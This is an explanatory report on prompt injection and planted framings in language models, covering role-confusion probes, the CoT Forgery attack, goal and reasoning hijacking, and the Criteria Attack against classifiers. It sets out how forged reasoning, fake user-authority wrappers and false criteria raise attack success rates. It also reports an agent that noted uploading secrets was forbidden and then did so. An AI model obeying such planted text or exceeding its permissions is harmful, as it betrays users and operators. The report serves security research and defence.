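# Concept injection and prompt injection: how third parties insert framings into a language model's reasoning

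## What is an injected framing, and how does it differ from an ordinary prompt injection?

An injected framing is a way of presenting a subject that an outsider puts into text a language model will read, in order to change what the model concludes or how it describes itself. Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from all the text before it. Much of that earlier text now comes from sources other than the model's developer or user, such as web pages, emails and other companies' software.

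Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to compare two vacuum cleaners. The assistant searches the web and opens a buyer's guide that the maker of the first machine wrote with AI readers in mind. Every figure in the guide is correct, but it presents noise as the measure experts use to judge vacuum cleaners, fills most of the page with decibel readings and leaves out suction, where the second machine is far better. The assistant recommends the first machine, although it would have recommended the second if it hadn't read the guide.

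The guide's maker is a third party, meaning anyone whose text reaches the model except the model's developer, the application's operator and the user. A framing is the wording, criteria, emphasis or selection used to present a matter, as distinct from the facts presented. The facts in the guide are sound, and the maker influenced the model only through criteria and selection.

The page could also contain a line, invisible to human visitors, instructing any AI to recommend the first machine and send the shopper's email address to the maker. That line would be an ordinary prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats untrusted text as if it had the authority of a trusted source. The injection fails if the model recognises that text on a web page has no authority to instruct it, but this doesn't protect the model from the lopsided guide, which contains no instructions.

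The two categories still overlap. A model might adopt the noise criterion because it mistakes that criterion for one of the operator's rules, in which case the framing has worked as a prompt injection. Or it might adopt the criterion as it would any plausible claim on a page it consults for the shopper. The recommendation is the same either way, so a reader can't tell from the answer alone which happened.

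### What reaches the model

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The tokens go into one sequence, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes as a single continuous stream containing the system instructions, the user's questions, the earlier conversation, fetched pages and the model's own reasoning. Applications divide the stream with labels called roles, which indicate to the model where each stretch of text comes from and how much authority it has. The table lists the roles in the shopping case, with their ranking from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave.

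| Role | Content in the shopping case | Writer | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | General rules for the product | The model's developer | Overrides everything below |
| Developer | Standing instructions for a shopping assistant | The operator | Overrides the user |
| User | The request to compare two machines | The shopper | Binding unless it conflicts with the rows above |
| Assistant | The model's reasoning, searches and answer | The model | None |
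| Tool | The buyer's guide | The maker of the first machine | None |

OpenAI calls the operator the "developer", hence the label in the second row. It also places a set of fixed rules above all of these, which no message can override. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives a shorter version of OpenAI's ranking, system over developer over user over tool, and describes how the company trains models to follow it.

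The equivalent document for the Claude models, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), makes a similar distinction but divides the sources differently. It calls Anthropic, operators and users "principals", whose instructions count, though their order is not a strict hierarchy. It calls search results, documents and tool outputs "conversational inputs". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but not simply carry them out.

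Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and it goes into the same stream as all other text. Under OpenAI's ranking, this reasoning has no authority to give instructions. But Ye and colleagues point out that its label also marks it as the model's own thinking, to be trusted and acted on. So if the noise criterion from the buyer's guide enters the assistant's reasoning, it gains a trusted status it didn't have in the guide. Models also sometimes mistake outside text for their own reasoning or for a trusted party's words, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion.

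Third parties can get text into the model's input through two main routes, retrieval and stored memory. In retrieval, the application fetches documents from the web or a private collection and adds them to the input before the model answers. Stored memory can make an injection last longer. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) noted in *Not what you've signed up for* that an injection copied into an assistant's memory can persist across sessions. If the shopping assistant saves a note that quietness matters most in household appliances, next month's comparison of dishwashers will start out biased toward quiet models, even though the buyer's guide is no longer in the input.

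A language model computes internal numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. A web author can influence these activations only through the words on the page.

These mechanisms rank sources by whose orders the model should follow, but they do much less to settle whose descriptions it should believe. Ye and colleagues write that tool output "should inform but not command". The buyer's guide follows that rule fully, since it contains no commands. Anthropic does ask Claude for appropriate scepticism towards content from unreliable websites, but this requires judgement about the content, which a role label cannot supply.

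### Where prompt injection comes from, and why SQL is a poor guide to it

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside warned it in the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. A day later the software developer Simon Willison called this "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He argued that it was a security hole, since companies were already selling software built on prompts like these. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection" in May 2022, and a Twitter user had written of a "prompt-injection attack" the same month, but Willison's post made the term common.

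Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. Programs send commands to databases in SQL, and a carelessly written website builds its command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the data early and add a command of their own. Applications built on GPT-3 did much the same thing when they joined a customer's text to a ready-made prompt. Databases have a reliable fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the value for the blank separately, so the database never interprets the value as a command.

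Willison hoped for something similar, a way to call the model with instructions in one slot and data in another. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for instruction and input, and that injections in the input field still worked. Within days, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added a note to the original post saying that the two-slot solution looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

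David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, observes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that for a database, an instruction is something the engine does, while data is something it stores or uses in a query. This difference lets a defence keep the two apart. A language model has no such formal boundary. It predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and commands and data are both tokens. Role labels do not create a boundary, since they are more tokens in the same stream, and a model follows them only as far as it has been trained to.

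David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that they cannot fully fix a language model, and so should limit the damage a confused model could do or keep it out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

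For injected framings the comparison with SQL breaks down a second time, and I think more deeply than the usual discussion allows.

If the two-slot prompt that Willison wanted existed and worked perfectly, the hidden order in the vacuum-cleaner page would have no effect. The noise-first guide would still influence the assistant's comparison, because the shopper wants the assistant to learn from what it reads. A comparison that ignored everything in the data slot would be useless.

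Security researchers also classify prompt injection by how it reaches the model. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, such as a shopper who types text meant to override the operator's rules. This overlaps with jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its safety rules, but Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the message impersonates a more privileged role. In indirect injection, the attack is in material that the model fetches or receives, and the user is usually the victim. Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect injection in February 2023 and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Attackers could put the text on a page that a search might return, send it in an email that an assistant would process, or trick users into pasting it in themselves.

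Pasting makes it harder to tell a third party's words from the user's. When a shopper copies the buyer's guide into the chat, the maker's words appear under the user's label. In OpenAI's example of how a model should handle pasted text, a user pastes in an article that ends with a stray request to search their email and forward the results. The assistant summarises the article but asks about the request before acting on it. A pasted framing contains no such request for the assistant to ask about.

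### Actions, conclusions and self-descriptions

An injection can change what a model does, as when the shopping assistant forwards an email address to the manufacturer. Ye and colleagues gave an agent, a model able to run commands on a computer, a web page to summarise, and counted an attack as successful when the agent uploaded a local file of secrets to an outside server. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) uses the term goal hijacking for injections that replace the model's task in this way. Such an attack leaves a visible mismatch that a defence can detect by checking actions against requests. In the shopping example, the user asked for a comparison, but the log contains an outgoing email.

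It can also change the model's conclusion without changing its task. Liu and colleagues call this reasoning hijacking and define it by three conditions: the task instruction is unchanged, no planted text directly commands a particular answer or a different task, and the final answer differs from the one the model gives without the planted text. In their example, an email contains text stating that only messages with active hyperlinks now count as spam. A spam message without links then passes as safe, because the filter is still doing its task but using the spammer's definition of spam. The buyer's guide meets the same three conditions.

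Researchers have worried that injections could distort a model's conclusions since the early work on indirect injection. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues listed "manipulated content" among their threats, including slanted summaries, concealed sources and undisclosed advertising. They also found that a model might run further searches for evidence to support what the injection claimed. Their injections mostly worked by giving the model orders. An attacker can therefore lead a model to a false conclusion by command or by framing, and a model that resists commands may still be vulnerable to framings.

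The remaining target is what a model says about itself. Suppose the buyer's guide ends by claiming that all shopping assistants have a built-in bias towards famous brands and deny it when asked. The shopper then asks the assistant whether it is biased, and it answers in the guide's terms. The shopper can't look up a model's biases the way they could look up a vacuum cleaner's suction figures. An attacker could try to make such a passage more credible by posing as the model's developer, but Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

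These targets overlap in practice. If the shopper has authorised the assistant to buy whichever machine it judges better, the lopsided guide leads to a purchase, and anyone reading the log would see the assistant doing exactly what its user asked. The following sections mainly cover conclusions and self-descriptions, and discuss hijacked actions where the same mechanism produces them.

### Two senses of "concept injection"

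In research, concept injection is an operation on a model's activations. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes how researchers record the pattern of activity associated with a known concept, add it to the model's activations in an unrelated context, and ask whether the model notices anything. Some people also use the phrase loosely to mean planting an idea in text that a model will read. From here on, "concept injection" has only the research sense, and "injected framing" refers to the planted text.

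Concept injection differs from prompt injection in the access it requires and the evidence it leaves. A researcher with control over the model's internals could add a pattern for "quietness" while the assistant compares vacuum cleaners, without any word about noise appearing in its input. The maker of the first machine lacks that control and has to put the words on a page. Those words stay in the record, where the model, the shopper or an auditor can in principle find them.

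### Counting flipped conclusions

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. For changed conclusions Liu and colleagues make this precise. They first run the model on clean inputs and keep only the cases it gets right. Then they add the planted text to those cases and count how many answers turn wrong:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{\,i \in S : f(I,\; x_i \,\Vert\, s_i) \neq y_i\,\}|}{|S|}$$

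Here *S* is the set of cases the model originally answers correctly, *I* is the trusted instruction, *x* is the outside material, *s* is the text the attacker appends to *x*, *y* is the correct answer, and *f* is the model's answer.

Suppose testers prepare 100 product comparisons in which one machine is plainly better. The assistant picks the right one in 80. With a slanted guide added, it gets 60 of those 80 wrong, so the attack success rate is 60/80, or 75%. The 20 comparisons it got wrong without the guide are left out of the calculation. Dividing by all 100 would lower the rate to 60% only because the assistant was already making mistakes.

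The formula does not account for answers that would change even without a slanted guide. If a neutral guide of the same length also flips 4 of the 80 answers, then 5 of the 75 percentage points may have nothing to do with the slant, and researchers can't detect this without such a control. Rates for different targets are also not interchangeable, because flipping 75% of correct judgements is a different outcome from inducing 75% of agents to upload a file.

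The formula also requires a known correct answer. Liu and colleagues used spam, toxic comments and negative film reviews, for which labelled collections exist. Real shopping questions are often less clear-cut, since a buyer with a sleeping baby may be right to care most about noise. Testers can still measure how much a slanted page changes the assistant's recommendations, but they can't call the change an error without a standard for what the assistant should have told the shopper.

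## Why do models mistake outside text for a trusted source or for their own reasoning?

According to Ye and colleagues, language models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, even when its role label indicates a different source. The buyer's guide in the shopping case is labeled as tool output, but if a line in it sounds like something a shopper would type, the assistant may treat it as the shopper's request. If a line sounds like the assistant's own reasoning, the assistant may treat it as a conclusion it has already reached.

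This account of role confusion combines two claims. The first, about perception, is that a model's activations reflect the source a text sounds like more strongly than the source on its label. The second, about authority, is that the model then gives the text the trust or obedience it would give the source the text sounds like. Either claim could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

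Training may explain the confusion. In ordinary conversations, a text's label matches its style, since user text looks like questions and requests, and reasoning looks like analysis. A model that judges by style will seldom be wrong on such data, so training does little to make it rely on the label alone. Ye and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that training a model on fixed pairings of role and task can teach it shortcuts that bypass the roles. Models can also pick up very small regularities. In the format of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, genuine reasoning begins directly after a label, with no space before the first word. Adding a space before that same word changes how strongly it registers as reasoning.

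Models could also infer who was speaking from plain text before developers introduced dedicated role labels. A language model asked "What is 1+1?" might once have continued with "What is 2+2?", so people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts by hand to get an answer. Developers later replaced the typed words with labels that software inserts and users can't write, but models kept the ability to infer the speaker from the text.

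### How a role probe works

In earlier experiments, researchers often found that moving an instruction from one role to another didn't change the model's output. This result couldn't show whether the model had misidentified the instruction's source or had identified it correctly but disregarded the ranking of roles. Ye and colleagues built role probes to measure directly which source the model assigns to a piece of text.

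A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Training one on real conversations would defeat the purpose, since label and style coincide there and a high score could reflect either. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the text constant and changing only the label:

1. They took 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens from large public collections of text, mostly from the web. The passages were not conversations or instructions.
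2. They made five copies of each passage and put each copy under a different label (system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool), which gave about 1,250 sequences per model.
3. They ran the sequences through the model and recorded its activations for each token.
4. They trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, to predict the label from a single token's activations. They did this separately for each layer, or stage of the model's computation, and mostly report results from the middle layers.

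The wording was identical in all five copies, so the classifier could succeed only by picking up the traces that the labels leave in the activations. After training, it assigns any token a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the reasoning role CoTness, from "chain of thought":

$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{CoT} \mid h_t)$$

Here *t* is a token and *h* stands for the model's activations at that token. Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles. With five roles, guessing would average 20% on each. A CoTness of 85% is the classifier's estimate from the activations, not what the model would answer if asked where the text came from.

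### The gardening conversation

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short chat with gpt-oss-20b. The user asks how to grow tomatoes, then where and when a beginner in Austin, Texas, should plant them. The model reasons before each answer. They ran the same words through the model under three labelling schemes and averaged the CoTness of the passages the model had originally written as reasoning.

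| Labels on the conversation | CoTness of the reasoning passages |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as user text | 85% |

With correct labels, the user's questions averaged 3% CoTness and the model's answers 5%. The classifier had never seen a conversation, so this clean separation is good evidence that it measures something real about roles. The scores hardly changed when the labels were removed, even though the classifier had learned only the effect of labels. Something else about the reasoning passages, most likely their style, has the same effect on the activations as the reasoning label.

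The last row imitates an attack because the text's style conflicts with its label. All of the text is labeled as the user's, but the reasoning passages score only 2% on Userness, and the model's answers score 92% on Assistantness.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models, since the result from one chat about tomatoes could have been chance. They moved text written by real users from the user label to the tool label, which is roughly what happens when a web page contains a fake user request. If labels determined how the models classify the source of text, Userness would fall to near zero and Toolness would rise to near 100%.

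| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Toolness, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The label lowers Userness by 3 to 12 points, but style has a larger effect in all four models. Text in the style of the models' own answers is even harder to relabel, keeping 85% to 98% Assistantness under the tool label.

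For the system role, position in the input matters most. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the input approaches 100% Systemness, and the score falls steadily from there. When Ye and colleagues placed a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens in, it scored about 5%. This could explain why other researchers have found that long system prompts lose priority over user messages, though Ye and colleagues tested the effect of position in only one model.

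The paper concludes from these results that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", the model's internal representations. The measurements don't support a claim that strong. The experiments show that label and style both contribute to the activation pattern a linear probe picks up, but the label might leave another trace that the probe misses. The paper concedes something close to this in a footnote, which describes the two signals as the same only "up to overlapping linear projections". Researchers could look for such a trace by training a probe on conversations with deliberately mismatched labels. If they found one, the model would have correct information about the source but fail to use it, and the remedy would be to train the model to use that information.

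### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues tested the claim about authority with an attack they call CoT Forgery. They placed text that resembled the target model's reasoning in a user message or a web page. The forged text ended with the conclusion that a forbidden request was permissible. A model that recognised the text as someone else's words should have examined the argument and rejected it.

They tried the attack on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test collection, using one message per request with no revisions. Without the forgery, the requests succeeded 0% to 4% of the time, and the models' published safety reports gave similarly low rates for standard jailbreaks. With the forgery, the success rate exceeded 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% for the three versions of GPT-5. The average was about 60%. Three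 models from Chinese developers did no better, with rates of 74% for MiniMax-M2, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 92% for GLM-4.6.

The researchers also tested forged reasoning on the web-reading agents from the file-upload test. A hidden command alone worked on at most 2% of pages, except with gpt-oss-20b, where it worked on 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. These figures count all attempts to upload the file, including failed ones. In one run printed in the paper, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, then did it anyway.

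A high success rate could mean that a model mistook the text for its own thinking, or that it was persuaded by a good argument from a stranger. To test this, Ye and colleagues replaced the justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. A model that was weighing the text as an outside argument would probably have found the absurd versions much less convincing.

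They then had a language model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, with instructions to preserve its content. Success fell from 61% to 10%, and it fell in every model they tested. This is the best evidence for the account, although it depends on the rewriting having left the argument intact. Damage to the argument may not matter much, since the absurd justifications suggest that its quality had little effect. But a rewrite can also make a text less emphatic or less confident, and those changes might lower compliance for reasons unrelated to roles.

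The probe results matched the models' behaviour. The forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, above the 68% that the model's genuine reasoning scored. Removing the style shifted them towards the user role, with 63% Userness. Ye and colleagues also tested four versions on gpt-oss-20b with only part of the style removed. Their CoTness was 75%, 65%, 60% and 42%, and their success rates were 58%, 42%, 42% and 26%, respectively.

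Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. CoTness after the full rewrite is 29% in the main text but 20% in the appendix. The 61% starting rate is attributed to gpt-oss-20b, yet the gpt-oss models exceeded 80% in the main test. The effect has the same direction throughout, but these discrepancies make its exact size uncertain.

### Does measured confusion predict success?

If role confusion causes these failures, the probe scores should predict which attacks work before the model has written anything. Ye and colleagues ranked 626 forgeries, an original and a rewritten version for each of 313 requests, by their CoTness scores. Forgeries in the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest-scoring group succeeded 90% of the time.

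Half of the 626 texts were rewrites, which had low CoTness and usually failed, so the ranking partly repeats the comparison between the two versions and is not fully independent evidence.

The experiment with ordinary prompt injections is more informative. The researchers kept one upload command fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 wrappers. Some explicitly claimed that the command came from the user, others claimed a different source, and some gave no source. The researchers embedded the wrapped commands in web pages, ran 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b and measured Userness on the words of the command alone. The attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

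Wrappers that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of all wrappers but all of the top 5% by Userness. A bare claim about the source therefore had much the same internal effect as a real label. Userness still predicted success when Ye and colleagues held the claimed source constant in a regression, which suggests the link was not just a result of these wrappers being better attacks. They estimate that a 10-point rise in Userness goes with odds of success about 1.8 times as high.

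This is still a correlation, because a wrapper could raise Userness and also make the model more compliant through a separate mechanism. A more direct test would change the role signal in the model's activations without changing the text.

### Perceiving a role or recognising an attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might refuse a hidden command. In role perception, the model recognises that the command comes from a web page and therefore has no authority, regardless of its content. In attack memorisation, the model has learned in training that requests to upload secrets, for example, tend to be attacks. Both lead to a refusal on familiar attacks, so a standard benchmark can't show which one caused it. On an unfamiliar attack, only role perception should still protect the model.

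Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely on memorisation, because the same models that resisted nearly every known jailbreak failed against forged reasoning, then a new attack. They also cite two other findings. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that human attackers who could revise their attempts often reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Li and colleagues found that models detect injections through shallow cues such as particular words.

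There is less evidence of role perception. Correctly labelled conversations produce the right scores, but so do conversations with no labels, so the scores don't show that the labels had any effect. The best evidence that labels matter is that Userness drops by 3 to 12 points when text moves from the user label to the tool label.

Memorisation doesn't explain everything either. Attackers who succeed after many revisions may have exploited some weakness other than misjudged roles. In the agent trials, 30% of the attempts with the highest Userness failed. These agents registered the command much as they would a user's request but didn't carry it out, which suggests they partly judged the request by its content. A model can plausibly depend on both mechanisms, but nobody has measured how much it depends on each.

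Developers could keep adding attacks to the training data, and Ye and colleagues expect that models will learn to recognise forged reasoning too. But they argue that a model that learns to suspect reasoning-like text, without being able to tell whose reasoning it is, must also suspect its own. Its chain of thought then becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do, and so less useful to anyone who monitors the model by reading it. Similarly, a model that treats every upload as suspicious will sometimes refuse a user who wants a file uploaded.

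This argument is strongest if models can't distinguish roles at all. If they can distinguish them weakly, as the effect of the labels suggests, training might strengthen that ability and limit the suspicion to outside text.

Schneier (2026) quoted the researchers' prediction in a short post on his security blog, *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*: without genuine role perception, defence against injection will remain a game of whack-a-mole. A reader, Clive Robinson, objected in the comments that even a completely rebuilt model wouldn't perceive roles infallibly, since people never have, and compared prompt injection to the tricks fraudsters play on humans. He may well be right about infallibility, but a model that misjudged the source of text less often would still be harder to attack.

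### How far the evidence reaches

Probes require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have only for models with published weights. Ye and colleagues therefore measured role scores in one set of models and tried forged reasoning on another, with little overlap between the two sets.

| Models | Role scores reported | Forged-reasoning results reported |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Yes |
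| Nemotron-3-Nano, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | No |
| o4-mini, GPT-5 (nano, mini and full) | No | Yes |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct, MiniMax-M2 | No | Yes |

The evidence for GPT-5 and o4-mini is behavioural. Forged reasoning worked on them and lost most of its effect when the style was removed. Role confusion explains that pattern well, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the explanation against the models' activations. The 1,000 agent trials, which give the clearest link between scores and attack success, used only gpt-oss-20b. The probed models are also fairly small, at 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), and the attack rates are for models from 2025. This report later covers how well newer models resist.

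In a follow-up, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) trained role probes on two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They gave each model 2,000 prompts containing an injection and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format, and separated the injections the model followed from those it didn't. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen injected prompt gets a higher role score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

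| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 0.802 | 0.757 |

In both models, successful injections stood out more on the role score than failed ones, as we would expect from role confusion. The difference is large for Qwen and small for Gemma.

Gupta and Tembey's study isn't a strict replication of Ye and colleagues' work, because it measured Systemness instead of Userness and CoTness and put the outside text in a user message instead of a tool output. Gupta and Tembey also strengthened some failed attacks by adding text that presented the injected instruction as authoritative, and kept the versions that then succeeded. The added text could raise Systemness by itself. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but 53 of the 800 on Qwen. Since Qwen shows the larger difference in Systemness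 between successful and failed attacks, this selection probably doesn't explain the whole result. Differences in length or wording between the two groups might still explain part of it. A measure of how far the model's attention shifted to the outside text separated successful from failed attacks even better than Systemness did, so role scores may capture only some of what leads a model to comply.

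A model could also perceive a role correctly and still ignore the ranking. Gupta and Tembey describe a study by Dong and colleagues of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. It covered 634 turns in which the model had met an injection and a probe had detected this in its activations. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Recognising a risk isn't the same as knowing which role a text belongs to, so this result doesn't contradict role confusion. But it casts doubt on whether better perception would be enough, because a model may also need training to act on what it has recognised.

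Even after the rewriting, 10% of the forgeries succeeded. The bare requests had succeeded at most 4% of the time, so the rewritten text still added at least 6 percentage points. Some of the style may have survived, since the rewrites kept a CoTness of 20% to 29%. Some models may also have accepted the argument while correctly treating it as somebody else's. Perceiving roles correctly doesn't protect a model in that case, just as it doesn't protect against the lopsided buyer's guide.

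## How can planted text change a conclusion without giving an order?

Requests for a judgement often don't say what standard to use. A spam filter's prompt may ask only whether an email is spam, and a shopper may ask which vacuum cleaner is better without saying what counts as better. A third party can plant text that supplies the missing standard. If the model adopts that standard, it still does the task its user set, but it reaches the conclusion the third party wanted.

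Liu and colleagues call this reasoning hijacking. In their spam example, the planted claim is that only emails with active hyperlinks count as spam. A filter that applies this false definition can pass a scam and still give a coherent explanation, since the email does lack links.

### The Criteria Attack

To measure how often this works, Liu and colleagues built an automated version, the Criteria Attack, which turns a common sign of something into a requirement for it. For example, spam often opens with a generic greeting. If planted text claims that only emails with a generic greeting are spam, then a scam that greets its victim by name counts as safe. The false rule looks plausible because generic greetings are a sign of spam. The attack also adds fabricated reasoning that applies the rule to the email and reaches the wrong verdict.

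The researchers used 1,000 emails (half of them spam), 1,000 Wikipedia comments (half toxic) and 2,000 film reviews (half negative). They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using each in turn as the target and as the writer of the planted text.

For comparison, they ran six goal-hijacking attacks, which order the model to output a particular label. The "combined" attack fakes a finished answer and then tells the model to ignore its instructions. The "topic" attack leads up to its order through an invented conversation. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, with and without a warning in the trusted prompt about malicious users.

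| Attack | Spam | Spam, with warning | Toxic comments | Toxic comments, with warning | Film reviews | Film reviews, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 92.7% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| Combined | 100% | 64.2% | 55.2% | 7.5% | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Topic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The warning cut the combined attack's success rate by more than a third in spam detection and nearly stopped the attack in the other two tasks, but it had little effect on the Criteria Attack. Two other prompt defences did slightly better in some tasks, but none of the three lowered the Criteria Attack's success rate by more than 9 percentage points. Liu and colleagues say this is because such defences target changes to the task, and the planted criteria don't change it.

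The topic attack contains an order, yet no warning affected it on Qwen3-4B, so an attack can work despite warnings for reasons other than the absence of orders. Its planted text was also longer than the Criteria Attack's, at about 400 tokens compared with about 200.

Results on the larger Gemma-3-27B fit the explanation better. The Criteria Attack stayed between 93.7% and 96.1% across all tasks and prompt defences. The same warning cut the topic attack from 99.9% to 45.6% on film reviews and from 93.5% to 73.1% on spam.

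Defining the standard in the trusted prompt didn't protect Qwen3-4B. The toxicity prompt described toxic comments as rude, disrespectful, hateful or otherwise likely to drive someone out of a discussion, while the spam prompt contained no definition. The model still reversed 89.9% of the toxicity judgements it had got right, nearly as many as for spam. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the definition may have helped a little.

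### How much do the false criteria contribute?

Reasoning hijacking requires that no planted text command an answer, and the full Criteria Attack comes close to violating this condition. The planted text labels the false rule as an instruction and attributes it to the system's settings. The fabricated reasoning is written in the first person, placed inside tags that mark it as thinking, and states the wrong verdict. None of this text commands a verdict, but it is made to look as if it comes from a trusted source, so the attack is partly a prompt injection. The fabricated reasoning also resembles the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues used to exploit role confusion.

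Liu and colleagues tested reduced versions of the attack, which help to separate these influences. These are the results on Qwen3-4B without a prompt defence:

| Planted text | Spam | Toxic comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria with fabricated reasoning | 92.7% | 89.9% | 78.2% |
| One criterion with fabricated reasoning | 90.3% | 86.6% | 91.4% |
| Randomly chosen criteria with fabricated reasoning | 89.7% | 68.5% | 42.1% |
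| Criteria without fabricated reasoning | 59.2% | 61.6% | 35.3% |

Without the fabricated reasoning, the criteria flipped 35% to 62% of correct answers on Qwen3-4B and 46% to 58% on Gemma-3-27B. These lower rates are better estimates of the effect of planted criteria alone, although the criteria are still worded as the ones to follow.

Extra text of any kind might flip some of a model's answers. Liu and colleagues didn't include a neutral passage of the same length, but two of their weaker goal-hijacking attacks serve as a rough substitute. These attacks added 23 and 49 tokens, compared with 55 for the bare criteria, and flipped at most 5% of Qwen3-4B's answers, so extra text alone probably explains little of the effect on that model.

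The random criteria test whether the model applies the planted rule. If it does, it should still label a spam email as spam when the email satisfies the criterion. Some random criteria will fail to fit the email by chance, so the attack should get weaker without disappearing. It got much weaker for toxic comments and film reviews but fell by only 3 points in spam detection, which suggests that Qwen3-4B may often have copied the fabricated verdict there without checking the rule against the email.

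Liu and colleagues also checked whether the model still did its original task under attack. They gave Gemma-3-27B one of four extra duties alongside spam detection, such as answering in a particular format. Under the Criteria Attack, the model performed three of the duties 98% of the time and the fourth 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the fourth when there was no attack. Under the goal-hijacking attacks, it performed none of them more than 49% of the time.

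This is good evidence that the model was still doing its operator's task, but it doesn't show how the model treated the planted rule. The model may have simply believed the rule, or it may have mistaken it for a new instruction from the operator. It would keep using the operator's format in either case. Measuring role scores on the words of the rule, as Ye and colleagues did for hidden commands, could help distinguish the two.

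### Models trained to ignore planted orders

The defences StruQ and SecAlign, which a later section explains, train a model to follow its trusted instruction and disregard orders in the data. Liu and colleagues ran both attacks against models trained this way.

| Task | StruQ, Criteria Attack | StruQ, topic attack | SecAlign, Criteria Attack | SecAlign, topic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 58.9% | 39.6% | 55.3% | 84.8% |
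| Toxic comments | 47.3% | 12.3% | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Film reviews | 56.1% | 7.2% | 22.8% | 3.4% |

The Criteria Attack worked better against StruQ than any of the six goal-hijacking attacks in all three tasks. This supports the researchers' conclusion that training a model to ignore planted orders leaves it vulnerable to false criteria.

The Criteria Attack did worse against SecAlign than against StruQ in every task, and the topic attack was far more successful on spam. SecAlign may therefore offer some protection against false criteria while still failing to block some orders. The comparison doesn't include the same models without the extra training, so we can't tell how much either method reduced the attack's success.

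### Which models and tasks are vulnerable

Each of the five models had at least one task on which the attack's success rate exceeded 80% with at least one writer of the planted text. But each model's vulnerability varied by task. gpt-oss-20b was unusually resistant on toxic comments, as was Qwen3-30B on film reviews. The planted text tended to be most effective when one of the two Qwen models wrote it.

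The attacker doesn't need access to the filter's real emails. In one test, Liu and colleagues derived the criteria from 1,000 artificial emails that a language model had written. Those criteria succeeded 97.9% of the time against Gemma-3-27B on real messages, compared with 96.1% for criteria from the real collection. Common signs of spam are apparently general enough to work on messages the attacker has never seen.

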